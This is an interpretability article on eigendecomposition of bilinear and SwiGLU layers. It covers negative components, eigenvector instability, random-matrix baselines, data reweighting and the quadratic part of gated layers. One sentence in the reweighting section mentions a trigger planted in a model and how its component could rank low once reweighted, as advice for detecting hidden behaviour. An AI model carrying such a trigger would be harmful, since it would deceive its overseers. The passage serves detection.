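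The last row of the table may never occur in practice. The strengths of sparse autoencoder features are never negative, so neither is $ab$. For such inputs, the negative eigencomponent at most cancels the positive one. When $a$ appears alone, the two cancel exactly and the layer's total response is zero. The negative eigencomponent therefore doesn't show that the layer suppresses the output whenever $a$ appears.

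### Reading a pair as one product

A positive and a negative component can be combined back into a single product. Let their eigenvalues be $p$ and $-n$, with eigenvectors $v_+$ and $v_-$. By the difference of two squares,

$$p(v_+ \cdot x)^2 - n(v_- \cdot x)^2 = (r \cdot x)(s \cdot x),$$

where

$$r = \sqrt{p}\,v_+ + \sqrt{n}\,v_-, \qquad s = \sqrt{p}\,v_+ - \sqrt{n}\,v_-.$$

Both $r$ and $s$ have length $\sqrt{p + n}$, and the cosine of the angle between them is $(p - n)/(p + n)$. The pair is equivalent to one bilinear neuron with the rows $r$ and $s$, even if hundreds of neurons in the layer contribute to it. Two positive components can't be combined this way, because in the plane of their eigenvectors their sum is zero only at the origin, while a product of two linear readings is zero along at least one line.

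For the negation circuit, $p = 0.62$ and $n = 0.66$, so the cosine is $-0.04/1.28 \approx -0.03$. The two readings are almost perpendicular. In the made-up example for this circuit, negative sentiment had a dot product of 0.4 with both eigenvectors, and negation had 0.4 with $v_+$ and −0.4 with $v_-$. The new readings separate them:

| Feature | $r \cdot x$ | $s \cdot x$ |
|---|---|---|
| Negative sentiment | 0.64 | −0.01 |
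| Negation | −0.01 | 0.64 |

So $r$ measures sentiment, $s$ measures negation, and the output is their product. When both features are present, the product is $0.63 \times 0.63 \approx 0.40$, the same as before. This description is easier to understand than the two eigenvectors, each of which mixes sentiment with negation. The real circuit should behave similarly, because Pearce and colleagues report that a sentiment feature alone activates both eigenvectors equally.

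Pairing also helps with the toy matrix for "swim", whose leading positive eigenvector mixed a pool, "love to" and clothes. The matrix also has an eigenvalue of $-\sqrt{2}$, with the eigenvector $\tfrac{1}{2}(\sqrt{2}, -1, -1)$. Combining the two components gives

$$2 \times \text{pool} \times (\text{“love to”} + \text{clothes}).$$

One reading contains only the pool, and the other lists the two things that can accompany it. "Love to" and clothes still share a reading, but they are now clearly alternatives.

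*Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders* (Dooms and Gauderis, 2025) uses products of two linear functions as its basic units. Each entry in the autoencoder's dictionary has the form $(l \cdot x)(r \cdot x)$, so it can be negative and has the same value for $x$ and $-x$. The analyst therefore doesn't have to match eigenvectors into pairs, but these units are learned from a model's activations rather than derived directly from its weights.

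Finding partners is easy when only one positive and one negative eigenvalue stand out, but with more of them the choice is ambiguous. For example, $a^2 + b^2 - c^2 - d^2$ equals both

$$(a + c)(a - c) + (b + d)(b - d)$$

and

$$(a + d)(a - d) + (b + c)(b - c).$$

Both cases have the same interaction matrix, so a researcher can't tell from it whether $a$ belongs with $c$ or with $d$. That takes other evidence, such as known features that line up with one set of readings and not the other.

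### Components that lower an output

Some negative components seem to count as evidence against an output, such as those that match strokes from another digit. Pearce and colleagues found the negative eigenvectors for 5 less intuitive than the positive ones, but the negative ones include an upward curve in the top right, where a 5 has a horizontal stroke. The first negative eigenvector for 4 shows a pattern that would most likely turn a 4 into a 9.

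The digit 1 shows why a classifier needs negative eigencomponents, because its first positive eigenvector responds most strongly to 4s. Suppose this eigenvector has an eigenvalue of 1, and the negative eigenvector that should correct it, which responds to horizontal lines, has an eigenvalue of −1. Each component contributes its eigenvalue times the square of the input's dot product with the eigenvector. A typical 1 might have dot products of 1 and 0, for a total of 1. A 4 with a longer upright stroke might have dot products of 1.2 and 1.1, for a total of $1.44 - 1.21 = 0.23$. The 4 activates the positive component more strongly but has the lower total. Pearce and colleagues inferred this cancellation from the pictures. Adding up the two components on real 4s would be a simple way to confirm it.

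Pearce and colleagues examined the components active on an image of a badly drawn 5. The positive activations for 5, 6 and 8 were about equal, since the image somewhat resembled all three. The model classified it correctly because the negative eigenvectors lowered the logit for 5 far less than the logits for 6 and 8, which Pearce and colleagues describe as correct classification through suppression. Negative components don't always matter this much, and they played little part when a 2 was misclassified as a 7.

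Pearce and colleagues' workshop paper gives a more complicated example, a digit classifier with two bilinear layers. They decomposed the second layer and typically found one large positive and one large negative eigenvalue for each digit. They then used each of the two eigenvectors as an output direction for the first layer. For the digit 6, the positive component squares (sharp 6-like lines minus vague shapes of other digits), and the negative component squares (sharp lines of other digits minus vague 6-like shapes). They suggest that this helps distinguish real 6s from similar digits. A similar digit activates the vague 6-like shapes, which lowers the logit, while a real 6 also has the sharp lines, which outweigh them.

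Treating the two components as a pair makes the pattern clearer. If their eigenvalues are equal in size, the difference of squares factors into

$$(\text{sharp} - \text{vague}) \times (\text{6-like} - \text{other}),$$

where each word stands for the total response to shapes of that kind. A sharp 6 makes both factors positive and raises the logit. A vague 6 makes the first factor negative, and a sharp 8 makes the second negative, so both lower it. The formula also predicts a mistake, since a vague image of another digit makes both factors negative and therefore raises the logit for 6. This reading depends on the researchers' descriptions of the pictures, but the predicted mistake would be easy to look for.

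The hardest case is the strongest negative component for "swim", which lowers the output among words related to swimming. Pearce and colleagues suspect that it corrects a prediction already in the residual stream. If so, that prediction probably comes from the attention layer. An attention head can raise "swim" just because a related word occurred earlier in the story, even where "swim" doesn't fit. The bilinear layer could replace this crude prediction with one based on more of the context.

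Some attention heads in GPT-2 small provide a precedent, since they suppress a token that earlier heads have copied. *Copy Suppression* (2023) reports that removing the copying heads reduces the suppressing heads' attention to that token, as one would expect if they respond to the existing prediction. This kind of causal evidence is missing for "swim". A first step could be to check in the weights whether the negative eigenvector for "swim" points along the unembedding direction of "swim", where a prediction already in the residual stream would appear.

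The toy matrix with the pool suggests another explanation. Its negative eigenvector responds most strongly to a pool without "love to" or clothes, and serves only to cancel the positive component's response to the pool alone. The negative "swim" component could likewise be one of two components that together compute an AND. On texts full of swimming words, the layer's total effect on "swim" would then be close to zero, whereas under the hypothesis of Pearce and colleagues it should be clearly negative. Adding up all the eigencomponents on these texts would help distinguish the two explanations.

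### When the sign is a convention

A classifier converts its logits into probabilities with the softmax function, which gives class $c$ the probability $e^{z_c} / \sum_k e^{z_k}$. Adding the same number to every logit multiplies the top and bottom of this fraction by the same factor and changes nothing. We can therefore add any symmetric matrix $M$ to the interaction matrices of all the classes without affecting a single prediction. The eigenvalues, however, do change. Take two classes with the outputs

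$$3x_1^2 - x_2^2 \qquad \text{and} \qquad -2x_1^2 + 2x_2^2.$$

Some negative eigenvalues depend on how the logits are written. For example, a model with two classes could have the logits $3x_1^2 - x_2^2$ and $-2x_1^2 + 2x_2^2$, each with one negative eigenvalue. Adding $x^\top M x = 2x_1^2 + x_2^2$ to both gives $5x_1^2$ and $3x_2^2$, which have none. In the first version, $x_2$ counts against the first class. In the second, it has no effect on the first class and counts more strongly for the second. Softmax depends only on the difference between the logits, so the model's probabilities are the same in both versions and neither description is more correct. If $M$ has off-diagonal entries, the eigenvectors can change too.

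Training may favour one version. Under plain gradient descent, the training error pushes the unembedding directions of the classes by amounts that add up to zero, and weight decay shrinks their average. If the average reaches zero, the interaction matrices of the ten digits also add up to zero, and a pattern that raises one digit has to lower at least one other. Some of the suppression in the digit classifiers may be a result of this bookkeeping. (They used a more complicated optimiser, AdamW, for which the argument is only approximate.)

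Decomposing the difference between two outputs removes the ambiguity, because $M$ cancels:

$$(Q_4 + M) - (Q_9 + M) = Q_4 - Q_9.$$

A positive component of this difference is evidence for a 4 over a 9, and a negative one is evidence for the reverse. Pearce and colleagues decomposed "True" minus "False" for this reason. For the badly drawn 5, the differences 5 − 6 and 5 − 8 would show which strokes decided the result, and we wouldn't have to choose between "supports 5" and "suppresses 6". Subtracting the average of nine other verbs from "swim" also cancels $M$, but the signs are then relative to those verbs, so a negative component may lower "swim" or raise the other verbs.

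A second ambiguity arises when all inputs have the same length. The eigenvectors are perpendicular and span the whole space, so the squared dot products $(v_i \cdot x)^2$ add up to $|x|^2$. Adding a number $c$ to every eigenvalue therefore adds $c|x|^2$ to the output, which is the same for every input. In the two-neuron example, adding 1 changes the eigenvalues from 3 and −1 to 4 and 0. The output for $(1, 1)$ rises from 6 to 8, and the output for $(1, -1)$ from −2 to 0. The two outputs still differ by 8, but there is no longer a negative component.

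Many transformers meet this condition because they rescale the vector to a fixed length before each MLP layer. The one-layer model used for "swim" has no such step, so this ambiguity doesn't affect it. Where it applies, decomposing a difference between outputs doesn't remove it. A negative eigenvalue then means only that the output is lower in that direction than in directions with an eigenvalue of zero.

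Zero is still a sensible baseline when most eigenvalues are close to it. In a 512-dimensional layer, adding 0.66 to every eigenvalue would remove an eigenvalue of −0.66, but hundreds of components that were near zero would then have eigenvalues of about 0.66. The function would be the same up to a constant, but it would no longer have a short description.

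## Why are the middle eigencomponents hard to interpret?

Most eigenvalues of an interaction matrix lie close to zero, between a few large positive ones and a few large negative ones. In the negation circuit, the 510 components other than the top two account for roughly half of the variation in the feature's activation. Inspecting these one at a time is unlikely to explain much. Their eigenvectors depend on tiny details of the weights and must be perpendicular even when the underlying features overlap. Their eigenvalues also don't reflect which inputs the model receives. But we can't ignore these components, because hundreds of small contributions can add up to as much as a few large ones.

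### Close eigenvalues leave the directions undecided

Suppose two eigenvalues are both equal to $\lambda$. Together their components contribute $\lambda\big((v_1 \cdot x)^2 + (v_2 \cdot x)^2\big)$, which is $\lambda$ times the squared length of the part of $x$ that lies in the plane of $v_1$ and $v_2$. We get the same length using any two perpendicular unit vectors in that plane, so any such pair is a valid pair of eigenvectors. A numerical library returns one of these pairs, but we can't learn anything about the model from which one it returns.

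Eigenvalues that are merely close behave in much the same way. As an illustration, take the matrix

$$\begin{pmatrix} a + g & \varepsilon \\ \varepsilon & a \end{pmatrix},$$

where $g$ is the gap between two eigenvalues and $\varepsilon$ is a small disturbance. Without the disturbance, the eigenvectors are the two axes. With it, they turn by an angle $\theta$ that satisfies $\tan 2\theta = 2\varepsilon/g$. For a disturbance of 0.01, this gives:

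| Gap between the eigenvalues | Turn of the eigenvectors |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.1° |
| 0.1 | 5.7° |
| 0.01 | 31.7° |
| 0.001 | 43.6° |

At 45°, each new eigenvector would be an equal mixture of the two old ones.

The Davis–Kahan theorem of 1970 extends this to matrices of any size. Yu, Wang and Samworth (2014), in *A useful variant of the Davis–Kahan theorem for statisticians*, give a convenient version:

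$$\sin\theta \le \frac{2\,\|E\|}{\text{gap}}.$$

Here $\|E\|$ is the largest absolute eigenvalue of the disturbance, and the gap is the distance to the nearest other eigenvalue of the original matrix. For a disturbance of 0.01 and a gap of 0.5, the eigenvector can turn by at most 2.3°, about twice the actual angle in the table. For a gap of 0.01, the right-hand side is 2, and since no sine exceeds 1, the theorem doesn't limit the turn. *Spectral Methods for Data Science* (2020) compares the gap to the strength of a signal and the disturbance to noise. *Davis-Kahan Theorem under a moderate gap condition* (2025) proves a new bound that works well when the disturbance is unrelated to the matrix, but it also requires a gap of some size.

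The weights of a trained model are fixed, and a computer can find their eigenvectors to many decimal places. The disturbance stands for any change to the weights that makes no important difference to the model, such as a few more training steps or rounding to a lower precision. If such a change would make the eigenvectors quite different, their exact directions are weak evidence about what the model has learned.

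A disturbance can also change the order of the eigenvectors. In an example by Yu and colleagues, a disturbance only just larger than half the gap between the eigenvalues 3 and 1 changes them to slightly less than 2 and exactly 2. The first eigenvector is then perpendicular to the original first eigenvector. Two training runs could therefore learn almost the same function and still have eigenvectors with a cosine similarity of zero at some rank, so a low similarity between middle eigenvectors would not show that the runs had learned different things.

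The gap between two eigenvalues depends on their signs, so 0.62 and −0.66 are 1.28 apart and their eigenvectors don't mix. Singular value decomposition ignores the signs. The matrix for the digit classifier's leading output direction has eigenvalues 0.34 and −0.35, so its singular values are only 0.01 apart. An eigenvalue routine is therefore safer for symmetric matrices.

When several eigenvalues are close together but far from the rest, the space spanned by their eigenvectors is stable even though the individual eigenvectors are not. Suppose two eigenvalues are 0.50 and 0.49 and all the others are at most 0.05. A disturbance of size 0.01 can thoroughly mix the first two eigenvectors, but the theorem limits the tilt of their plane to at most 3.7°, so it makes sense to interpret the plane as a whole.

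*On the Analysis and Interpretation of Inhomogeneous Quadratic Forms as Receptive Fields* (Berkes and Wiskott, 2006) describes a case like this in neuroscience, where quadratic functions learned from natural images served as models of neurons in the visual cortex. The two largest eigenvalues of one function were 6.56 and 6.54. Both eigenvectors showed stripes with the same orientation, but one set was shifted by a quarter of a cycle. Mixing the two eigenvectors in different proportions moves the stripes to any position in between. The function therefore responds to stripes of this orientation wherever they fall in the patch, as many real neurons do. Neither eigenvector shows this by itself. *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* reports a similar pattern in quadratic autoencoders, where the subspace is stable although the individual dictionary entries vary.

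### How crowded is the middle?

In an appendix, Pearce and colleagues plot the eigenvalues for the not-good feature against those of a random symmetric matrix whose entries have the same standard deviation. They describe only the two leading eigenvalues as outliers. The comparison is useful because the eigenvalues of random matrices follow a predictable distribution. If a large symmetric matrix has $n$ rows and independent entries with standard deviation $\sigma$, nearly all its eigenvalues lie between $-2\sigma\sqrt{n}$ and $2\sigma\sqrt{n}$, and their histogram forms a half-ellipse.

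With 512 rows and the reported standard deviation of 0.004 for typical interactions, this range runs from −0.18 to 0.18. The eigenvalues 0.62 and −0.66 are more than three times as far from zero as its edges. The range is only a rough guide for the real layer, because the 0.004 comes from interactions between sparse autoencoder features, not between coordinates.

A random matrix of this size has 512 eigenvalues in an interval 0.36 wide, so the average gap is about 0.0007. Suppose further training changes every entry by a random amount of around 0.0004, a tenth of an entry's typical size. By the formula for two eigenvalues, an eigenvector in this interval would turn about 24° towards a neighbouring one, and hundreds of others are nearly as close. An eigenvector with an eigenvalue of 0.62 would turn by less than 1° in total.

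A random background also hides weak features. Imagine adding one real feature $f$ to the random matrix, in the form $wff^T$, where $w$ is its weight. A standard result in random matrix theory predicts the eigenvalue it produces and how well the corresponding eigenvector matches $f$:

| Weight of the feature | Resulting eigenvalue | Cosine similarity with the feature |
|---|---|---|
| 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.99 |
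| 0.2 | 0.24 | 0.89 |
| 0.1 | 0.18, at the edge of the random range | 0.43 |
| 0.05 | None outside the random range | Close to 0 |

Below a weight of about 0.09, the feature is spread thinly over all the eigenvectors, and no single one points noticeably towards it.

A spectrum that looks random doesn't prove that the middle components are noise. If a layer used thousands of weak features in many different directions, some raising the output and some lowering it, the middle of its spectrum would look much like that of a random one.

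Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2024), in *Small Singular Values Matter*, made a similar comparison for the weight matrices of the language models BERT, Pythia and Llama-8B, using the Marchenko-Pastur law to predict the range of singular values for a random rectangular matrix. Singular vectors whose values fell outside this range often lined up with the main directions in which the model's activations vary. In one BERT matrix, the cosine similarity between them was above 0.5 in a space of 768 dimensions, and it was considerably lower for singular values inside the range. This supports using a random baseline to find learned structure.

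But some of the values outside the range were unusually small, including in matrices of Llama's gated layers, and their singular vectors also lined up with the activations. Removing small singular values increased the models' prediction error. The damage was considerable after fine-tuning (further training on a specific task), even where the same values had seemed unimportant before. Staats and colleagues studied single weight matrices, whose small singular values aren't the same as small eigenvalues of an interaction matrix, but their results are still a good reason to test small values before treating them as noise.

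### Perpendicular eigenvectors and overlapping features

The spectral theorem makes the eigenvectors perpendicular, but nothing makes a model's features perpendicular. As an illustration, let $f$ and $g$ be two features of length 1 with a cosine similarity of 0.6, and let the output be $(f \cdot x)^2 + (g \cdot x)^2$. The interaction matrix is $Q = ff^T + gg^T$, so

$$Q(f + g) = 1.6\,(f + g), \qquad Q(f - g) = 0.4\,(f - g).$$

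The eigenvectors point along the sum and the difference of the features, and neither matches a feature.

| Input | From $f$ | From $g$ | From the sum, eigenvalue 1.6 | From the difference, eigenvalue 0.4 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $f$ | 1 | 0.36 | 1.28 | 0.08 | 1.36 |
| $g$ | 0.36 | 1 | 1.28 | 0.08 | 1.36 |
| $f + g$ | 2.56 | 2.56 | 5.12 | 0 | 5.12 |
| $f - g$ | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0 | 0.32 | 0.32 |

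The first eigenvector shows what the features have in common, and the second shows how they differ. If $f$ and $g$ were two versions of a stroke at slightly different heights, the first eigenvector would look like a blurred stroke and the second like a stroke with a negative copy beside it. The second eigenvalue is only a quarter of the first, although the layer weights both features equally.

The difference grows with more features. Ten features with a cosine similarity of 0.6 between every pair give one eigenvalue of 6.4, along their sum, and nine eigenvalues of exactly 0.4. The leading eigenvector again shows what the features have in common. Everything that distinguishes them lies in a nine-dimensional space, where the eigenvectors are arbitrary because the eigenvalues are equal. Grouping related features made the negation circuit easy to read, but it also puts the details in the middle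 of the spectrum.

Superposition makes interpretation harder. For example, three equally weighted features at 120 degrees to each other in a plane give an interaction matrix with two eigenvalues of 1.5. The decomposition has only two eigenvectors for the three features, and because the eigenvalues are equal, any perpendicular pair in the plane is a valid choice.

We can't determine from the interaction matrix alone which features produced it. Berkes and Wiskott show that we can scale each eigenvector with a positive eigenvalue by the square root of that eigenvalue, rotate the scaled vectors among themselves, and get a different sum of squares with the same output. The same is true of the eigenvectors with negative eigenvalues, if we use the eigenvalues' absolute values. In the example, rotating the scaled eigenvectors by 45° recovers $f$ and $g$ exactly, but every other angle gives an equally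 correct description of the matrix.

Applying random rotations to the striped function reduced the largest weight from 3.28 to around 1.5. The patterns became less structured, although the orientation and width of the stripes were still recognisable. The eigendecomposition concentrates as much weight as possible in the first components, which makes it a good summary, but a layer's features needn't be arranged that way.

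Pearce and colleagues acknowledged both problems in their workshop paper. They expected that perpendicular eigenvectors could split one feature among several components, and that some eigenvectors might make sense only together with others that are often active at the same time. They left such combinations to future work and concluded that eigendecomposition would not yield features with a single meaning on its own. In their ICLR paper, they again did not guarantee that an eigenvector has one meaning, and they expected perpendicularity to limit interpretability when many eigenvalues are large. They suggested learning a sparse dictionary from the interaction tensor, which is one of several ways to allow overlapping directions.

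Their thought experiment in the workshop paper shows how unrelated features can end up in one eigenvector. If each digit occupied only one quadrant of the image, they would expect single eigenvectors to contain a separate pattern for each quadrant. A small calculation supports this. Let $a$ and $b$ be the strengths of two perpendicular features that never occur together, and let the output be

$$a^2 + b^2 + 2q\,ab.$$

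The product $ab$ is always zero, so $q$ has no effect on any real input and the training error does not depend on it. But if $q$ is 0.01, the eigenvalues are 1.01 and 0.99, and each eigenvector contains both features in equal amounts. If the second feature had a weight of 0.5 instead of 1, the same $q$ would rotate the eigenvectors by only about 1°. Unrelated features are therefore most likely to mix when their weights are similar, as many weights must be in the crowded middle of the spectrum.

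### The eigenvalues ignore the data

An eigenvalue gives a component's contribution to the output when the dot product $v \cdot x$ is 1. How large the dot product usually is depends on the data. Averaged over many inputs, the contribution is

$$\lambda\, v^T C v, \qquad C = \text{average of } xx^T.$$

If the average input is zero, $C$ is the covariance matrix, which measures how much the inputs vary in each direction. The two-neuron example has an eigenvalue of 3 along $(1, 1)$ and −1 along $(1, -1)$. If the inputs have a variance of 1 along $(1, 1)$ and 9 along $(1, -1)$, the components contribute 3 and −9 on average, so the component whose eigenvalue is smaller in magnitude has three times the effect.

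We can include the data in the decomposition itself. Write each input as $x = C^{1/2}z$, where $C^{1/2}$ is the symmetric matrix whose square is $C$. The new variable $z$ varies equally in all directions, and the output becomes

$$x^TQx = z^T\tilde{Q}z, \qquad \tilde{Q} = C^{1/2}\,Q\,C^{1/2}.$$

We then find the eigenvectors of $\tilde{Q}$ instead of $Q$. In the example, its eigenvalues are 3 and −9.

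Here the eigenvectors stay the same, but in general they change too. Suppose $x_1$ and $x_2$ are uncorrelated and have standard deviations of 2 and 0.5. Then

$$\tilde{Q} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 2 & 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 2 \\ 2 & 0.25 \end{pmatrix},$$

with eigenvalues of about 4.87 and −0.62. The negative eigenvalue was a third as large as the positive one and is now only an eighth. The new components still add up to the exact output, and their dot products with the data are uncorrelated and have equal variance. By comparison, ranking the original eigenvectors by average activation, as Pearce and colleagues did for one figure, changes their order but not their directions.

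Reweighting makes the analysis depend on a dataset, which can hide rare behaviour. Suppose a component has an eigenvalue of 0.5, but ordinary text has a variance of only 0.0001 along its eigenvector. Its weighted eigenvalue is about 0.00005, so it drops to the bottom of the list. An unusual input whose dot product with the eigenvector is 5 would still raise the output by 12.5. If somebody had planted a trigger in the model, as in the experiment with the black diamond, its component might rank high by original eigenvalue but low by weighted eigenvalue, so a researcher looking for hidden behaviour should examine both.

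The data matter in another way when the average input isn't zero. Take a middle component with an eigenvalue of 0.05, and suppose its dot product with the input averages 10 and varies around this by an amount $\delta$ with a standard deviation of 1. Its contribution is

$$0.05\,(10 + \delta)^2 = 5 + \delta + 0.05\,\delta^2.$$

The constant 5 is the same for every input, and the squared term is small. That leaves $\delta$ itself, so the component is almost linear and has a much larger effect than its eigenvalue suggests. Berkes and Wiskott analysed quadratic functions with an explicit linear term, and they warn that one can't generally neglect this term when interpreting the eigenvectors.

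They also point out that the input with the strongest response may be very unlike the usual inputs. If a function's output for this input is far outside its normal range, other inputs are probably a better guide to its usual behaviour. This applies to leading eigenvectors too, but their large eigenvalues at least help compensate for a small overlap with the data.

### Small components add up

Suppose the inputs follow a standard Gaussian distribution, so that they vary equally and independently in every direction. Each squared dot product $(v_i \cdot x)^2$ then has a variance of 2, and the dot products are independent because the eigenvectors are perpendicular. The variance of the output is therefore

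$$2\lambda_1^2 + 2\lambda_2^2 + \dots = 2\sum_i \lambda_i^2.$$

The leading pair of eigenvalues in the negation circuit, 0.62 and −0.66, contributes $2 \times (0.384 + 0.436) = 1.64$ to the variance of the output. If each of the other 510 eigenvalues had a magnitude of 0.04, about 16 times smaller, together they would contribute almost the same amount, $2 \times 510 \times 0.0016 = 1.63$. The correlation between the pair's output and the full output would then be only $\sqrt{0.5} \approx 0.71$.

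The 0.04 is illustrative. For the real circuit, we can make a rough estimate from the typical interaction size of 0.004. If this were the standard deviation of all $512 \times 512$ entries, the squared eigenvalues would sum to about 4.2. The leading pair would contribute 0.82, about a fifth, and under Gaussian inputs its correlation with the output would be about 0.44. Pearce and colleagues measured 0.66, which suggests that real activations vary more along the leading eigenvectors than along the others. However, the estimate assumes that the autoencoder's features point in all directions equally. If they favour the leading eigenvectors, the true sum of squared eigenvalues is probably smaller.

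Two groups of components can contribute equal variance but produce large values at different rates, because a sum of many small independent terms rarely strays far from its average, while a single squared dot product is occasionally very large. In the illustrative case, with half of the small eigenvalues negative, the leading pair would raise the output by more than 5 on about 0.3% of inputs, compared with about 0.005% for the 510 small components. This may help explain why a few eigenvectors predict a feature's strong activations better than its weak ones. The middle components mostly matter for ordinary, moderate values, where they can determine whether a feature is slightly active or inactive.

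### A different way to read them

Berkes and Wiskott faced the same problem with functions of 50 input dimensions, which they had learned from small image patches in motion by looking for outputs that change as slowly as possible over time. The first and last eigenvectors were easy to interpret, but most of the others were not, although some had large enough eigenvalues to produce a strong response.

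They argue that one should look directly only at the eigenvectors with the largest positive and the largest negative eigenvalue. The others describe changes to these patterns. In one dimension, for example, let the preferred pattern be the bump $(0, 1, 2, 1, 0)$, and let another eigenvector point along $(-0.5, -1, 0, 1, 0.5)$. The second vector doesn't resemble a bump, but adding it to the first gives $(-0.5, 0, 2, 2, 0.5)$, a bump that has moved to the right. The second vector therefore describes a shift that changes the function's output little. In their example, an eigenvector that was hard to interpret by itself bends the preferred edge into a curve.

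To see how much change a function tolerates, they start from the preferred input and turn it gradually towards another eigenvector, keeping its length fixed. For a purely quadratic function, the output after a turn of $\alpha$ is proportional to

$$\lambda_1 \cos^2\alpha + \lambda_i \sin^2\alpha.$$

With eigenvalues of 6.56 and 6.54, turning the input from the first eigenvector towards the second hardly changes the output, even at 90°. If the second eigenvalue is zero, the output falls to 80% of its original value at about 27° and to zero at 90°. So the approach works best for eigenvalues that are a sizeable fraction of the largest one. If an eigenvalue is close to zero, its direction contributes almost nothing to the output, and turning towards it only weakens the preferred pattern.

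Berkes and Wiskott also tested which of these tolerated changes were unlikely to arise by chance. They generated 50,000 random quadratic functions with the same average output and variance on the image data as the learned functions. From each random function, they took one value for how quickly the output falls in some direction away from the preferred input. They counted a direction in a learned function as significant if the output fell more slowly along it than expected from the random functions, at a 95% confidence level.

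Of the 2,450 directions in 50 functions, 28% were significant, far more than the about 5% expected by chance. The tolerance for shifted stripes passed in every function, and 46 of the 50 functions had at least three significant directions. The test applies only to individual directions, because the eigenvalues of one function aren't independent.

This is a better baseline than a random matrix with matching entries because it takes the inputs into account. Nobody seems to have applied it to a bilinear layer in a language model, and the exact procedure would require a lot of computation. It treats every product of two inputs as a separate variable and removes the correlations between these variables. For 50 inputs there are 1,275 products, but for 512 there are 131,328, and their covariance matrix would have about 17 billion entries. An approximation that requires less computation would be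 to compare the eigenvalues of the reweighted matrix $\tilde{Q}$ with those of random symmetric matrices of the same overall size.

### What can we leave out?

Whether a component can be dropped depends on the purpose. A handful of eigenvectors per class is enough to classify digits. For a language model, the direct test is to delete the middle components and measure how much worse the model predicts new text.

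Deleted components should be replaced with their average contribution. If all 510 small eigenvalues in the illustrative case were positive, the components would add 20.4 to the output on average, with a standard deviation of about 1.3. Replacing them with zero would lower every output by about 20.4 and make them look essential, while replacing them with the constant 20.4 would preserve most of the function.

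The results of Staats and colleagues suggest that the test should include the tasks on which a model was fine-tuned, because deletions that hardly affect general text may damage performance on those tasks. The test should also include inputs on which a feature is inactive.

A component that matters for the output may still have an eigenvector with no meaning of its own. A researcher could check this by recomputing the eigenvectors after changing the weights slightly or training the model a little longer. If individual eigenvectors change but a group of them spans nearly the same space, only the group is worth interpreting. If that space changes too, it is better to treat the group's contribution as a single remainder.

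Pearce and colleagues hope that the weights left out of a circuit could at least be used to guarantee a limit on the error. For inputs with a squared length of 512, which is typical after normalisation, dropping eigenvalues of up to 0.04 can change the output by at most $0.04 \times 512 \approx 20.5$. This is about 16 times the standard deviation of the dropped part in the Gaussian example. The limit is useful only if the dropped eigenvalues are much smaller, which weight decay during training can help achieve.

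## Does the method work on the gated layers of existing models?

The method works only partly on gated layers, because the interaction matrix we can compute from a gated layer's weights describes only part of what the layer does. Nearly all the eigenvectors described so far came from models trained with bilinear layers, whereas most published language models use gated ones.

According to *Training-free Truthfulness Detection via Sparse MLP Value Vectors* (2025), Llama-2, Llama-3 and Qwen3 use SwiGLU, while Gemma-2 uses GeGLU, which has a GELU gate instead. The newer Qwen3.5 models still use SwiGLU, according to *QuLoC* (2026). The 4-billion-parameter version has 32 layers, each with 2,560 input dimensions and 9,216 neurons. An interaction matrix for one of these layers has about 6.6 million entries, so computing its eigenvectors is easy. Not every recent model has a gate. The Nemotron-3 architecture,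 described in *Training nGPT* (2026), uses a squared ReLU.

### Half of a bilinear layer

The useful fact about SiLU is that

$$\text{SiLU}(z) - \text{SiLU}(-z) = z\,\big(\text{sigmoid}(z) + \text{sigmoid}(-z)\big) = z,$$

because the two sigmoids always add up to 1. Take one neuron of a SwiGLU layer without biases, and call its gate input $g = v \cdot x$ and its other input $r = w \cdot x$. Its output is $r\,\text{SiLU}(g)$. If we replace $x$ with $-x$, both inputs change sign and the output becomes $-r\,\text{SiLU}(-g)$. The average of the two outputs is

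$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,r\,\big(\text{SiLU}(g) - \text{SiLU}(-g)\big) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,r g.$$

This is half of what a bilinear neuron with the same weights would compute. The projection $P$ only takes weighted sums of neurons, so the same holds for the whole layer:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(\text{SwiGLU}(x) + \text{SwiGLU}(-x)\big) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{Bilinear}(x).$$

For example, if the gate input at $x$ is 4 and the other input is 1, the output is $\text{SiLU}(4) \times 1 = 3.928$. At $-x$ the inputs are −4 and −1, and the output is $\text{SiLU}(-4) \times (-1) = 0.072$. The average of the two outputs is 2, half of $4 \times 1$.

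*Transformers trained on proteins can learn to attend to Euclidean distance* (2025) proves the special case where both of the neuron's inputs equal $x$, so its outputs at $x$ and $-x$ sum to $x^2$. The identity also holds for GELU and ReLU gates, which have the same property as SiLU. It fails for the original sigmoid gate, where the average is $\tfrac{1}{2}\,r\tanh(g/2)$. A similar argument works for the squared ReLU, which has no gate, because its outputs at $g$ and $-g$ average to $g^2/2$.

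Biases would break the identity, because they don't change sign with $x$, but Llama-style implementations typically omit them, as *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) notes. For any output direction, we can therefore describe the quadratic part of the SwiGLU layer exactly by building the matrix $Q$ without the gate function and halving its eigenvalues.

### What the quadratic part misses

Shi and Fu (2026), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation*, use this identity to reconstruct a layer's weights from its outputs at chosen inputs. They also derive the part that the average removes. SiLU splits into

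$$\text{SiLU}(z) = \frac{z}{2} + \frac{z}{2}\tanh\frac{z}{2},$$

where tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1. The neuron's output is therefore $\tfrac{1}{2}rg$ plus a remainder of $\tfrac{1}{2}rg\tanh(g/2)$.

| Gate input $g$ | Other input $r$ | Quadratic part | Remainder | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 1.928 | 3.928 |
| −4 | −1 | 2 | −1.928 | 0.072 |
| 4 | −1 | −2 | −1.928 | −3.928 |
| −4 | 1 | −2 | 1.928 | −0.072 |

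Adding the remainder nearly doubles the quadratic part when the gate is wide open and nearly cancels it when the gate is closed. The quadratic part is 2 in the first two rows, although the gate is open in one and closed in the other. An explanation based on eigenvectors can therefore be badly wrong for any single input, even though it is exactly right for the average of the outputs at $x$ and $-x$.

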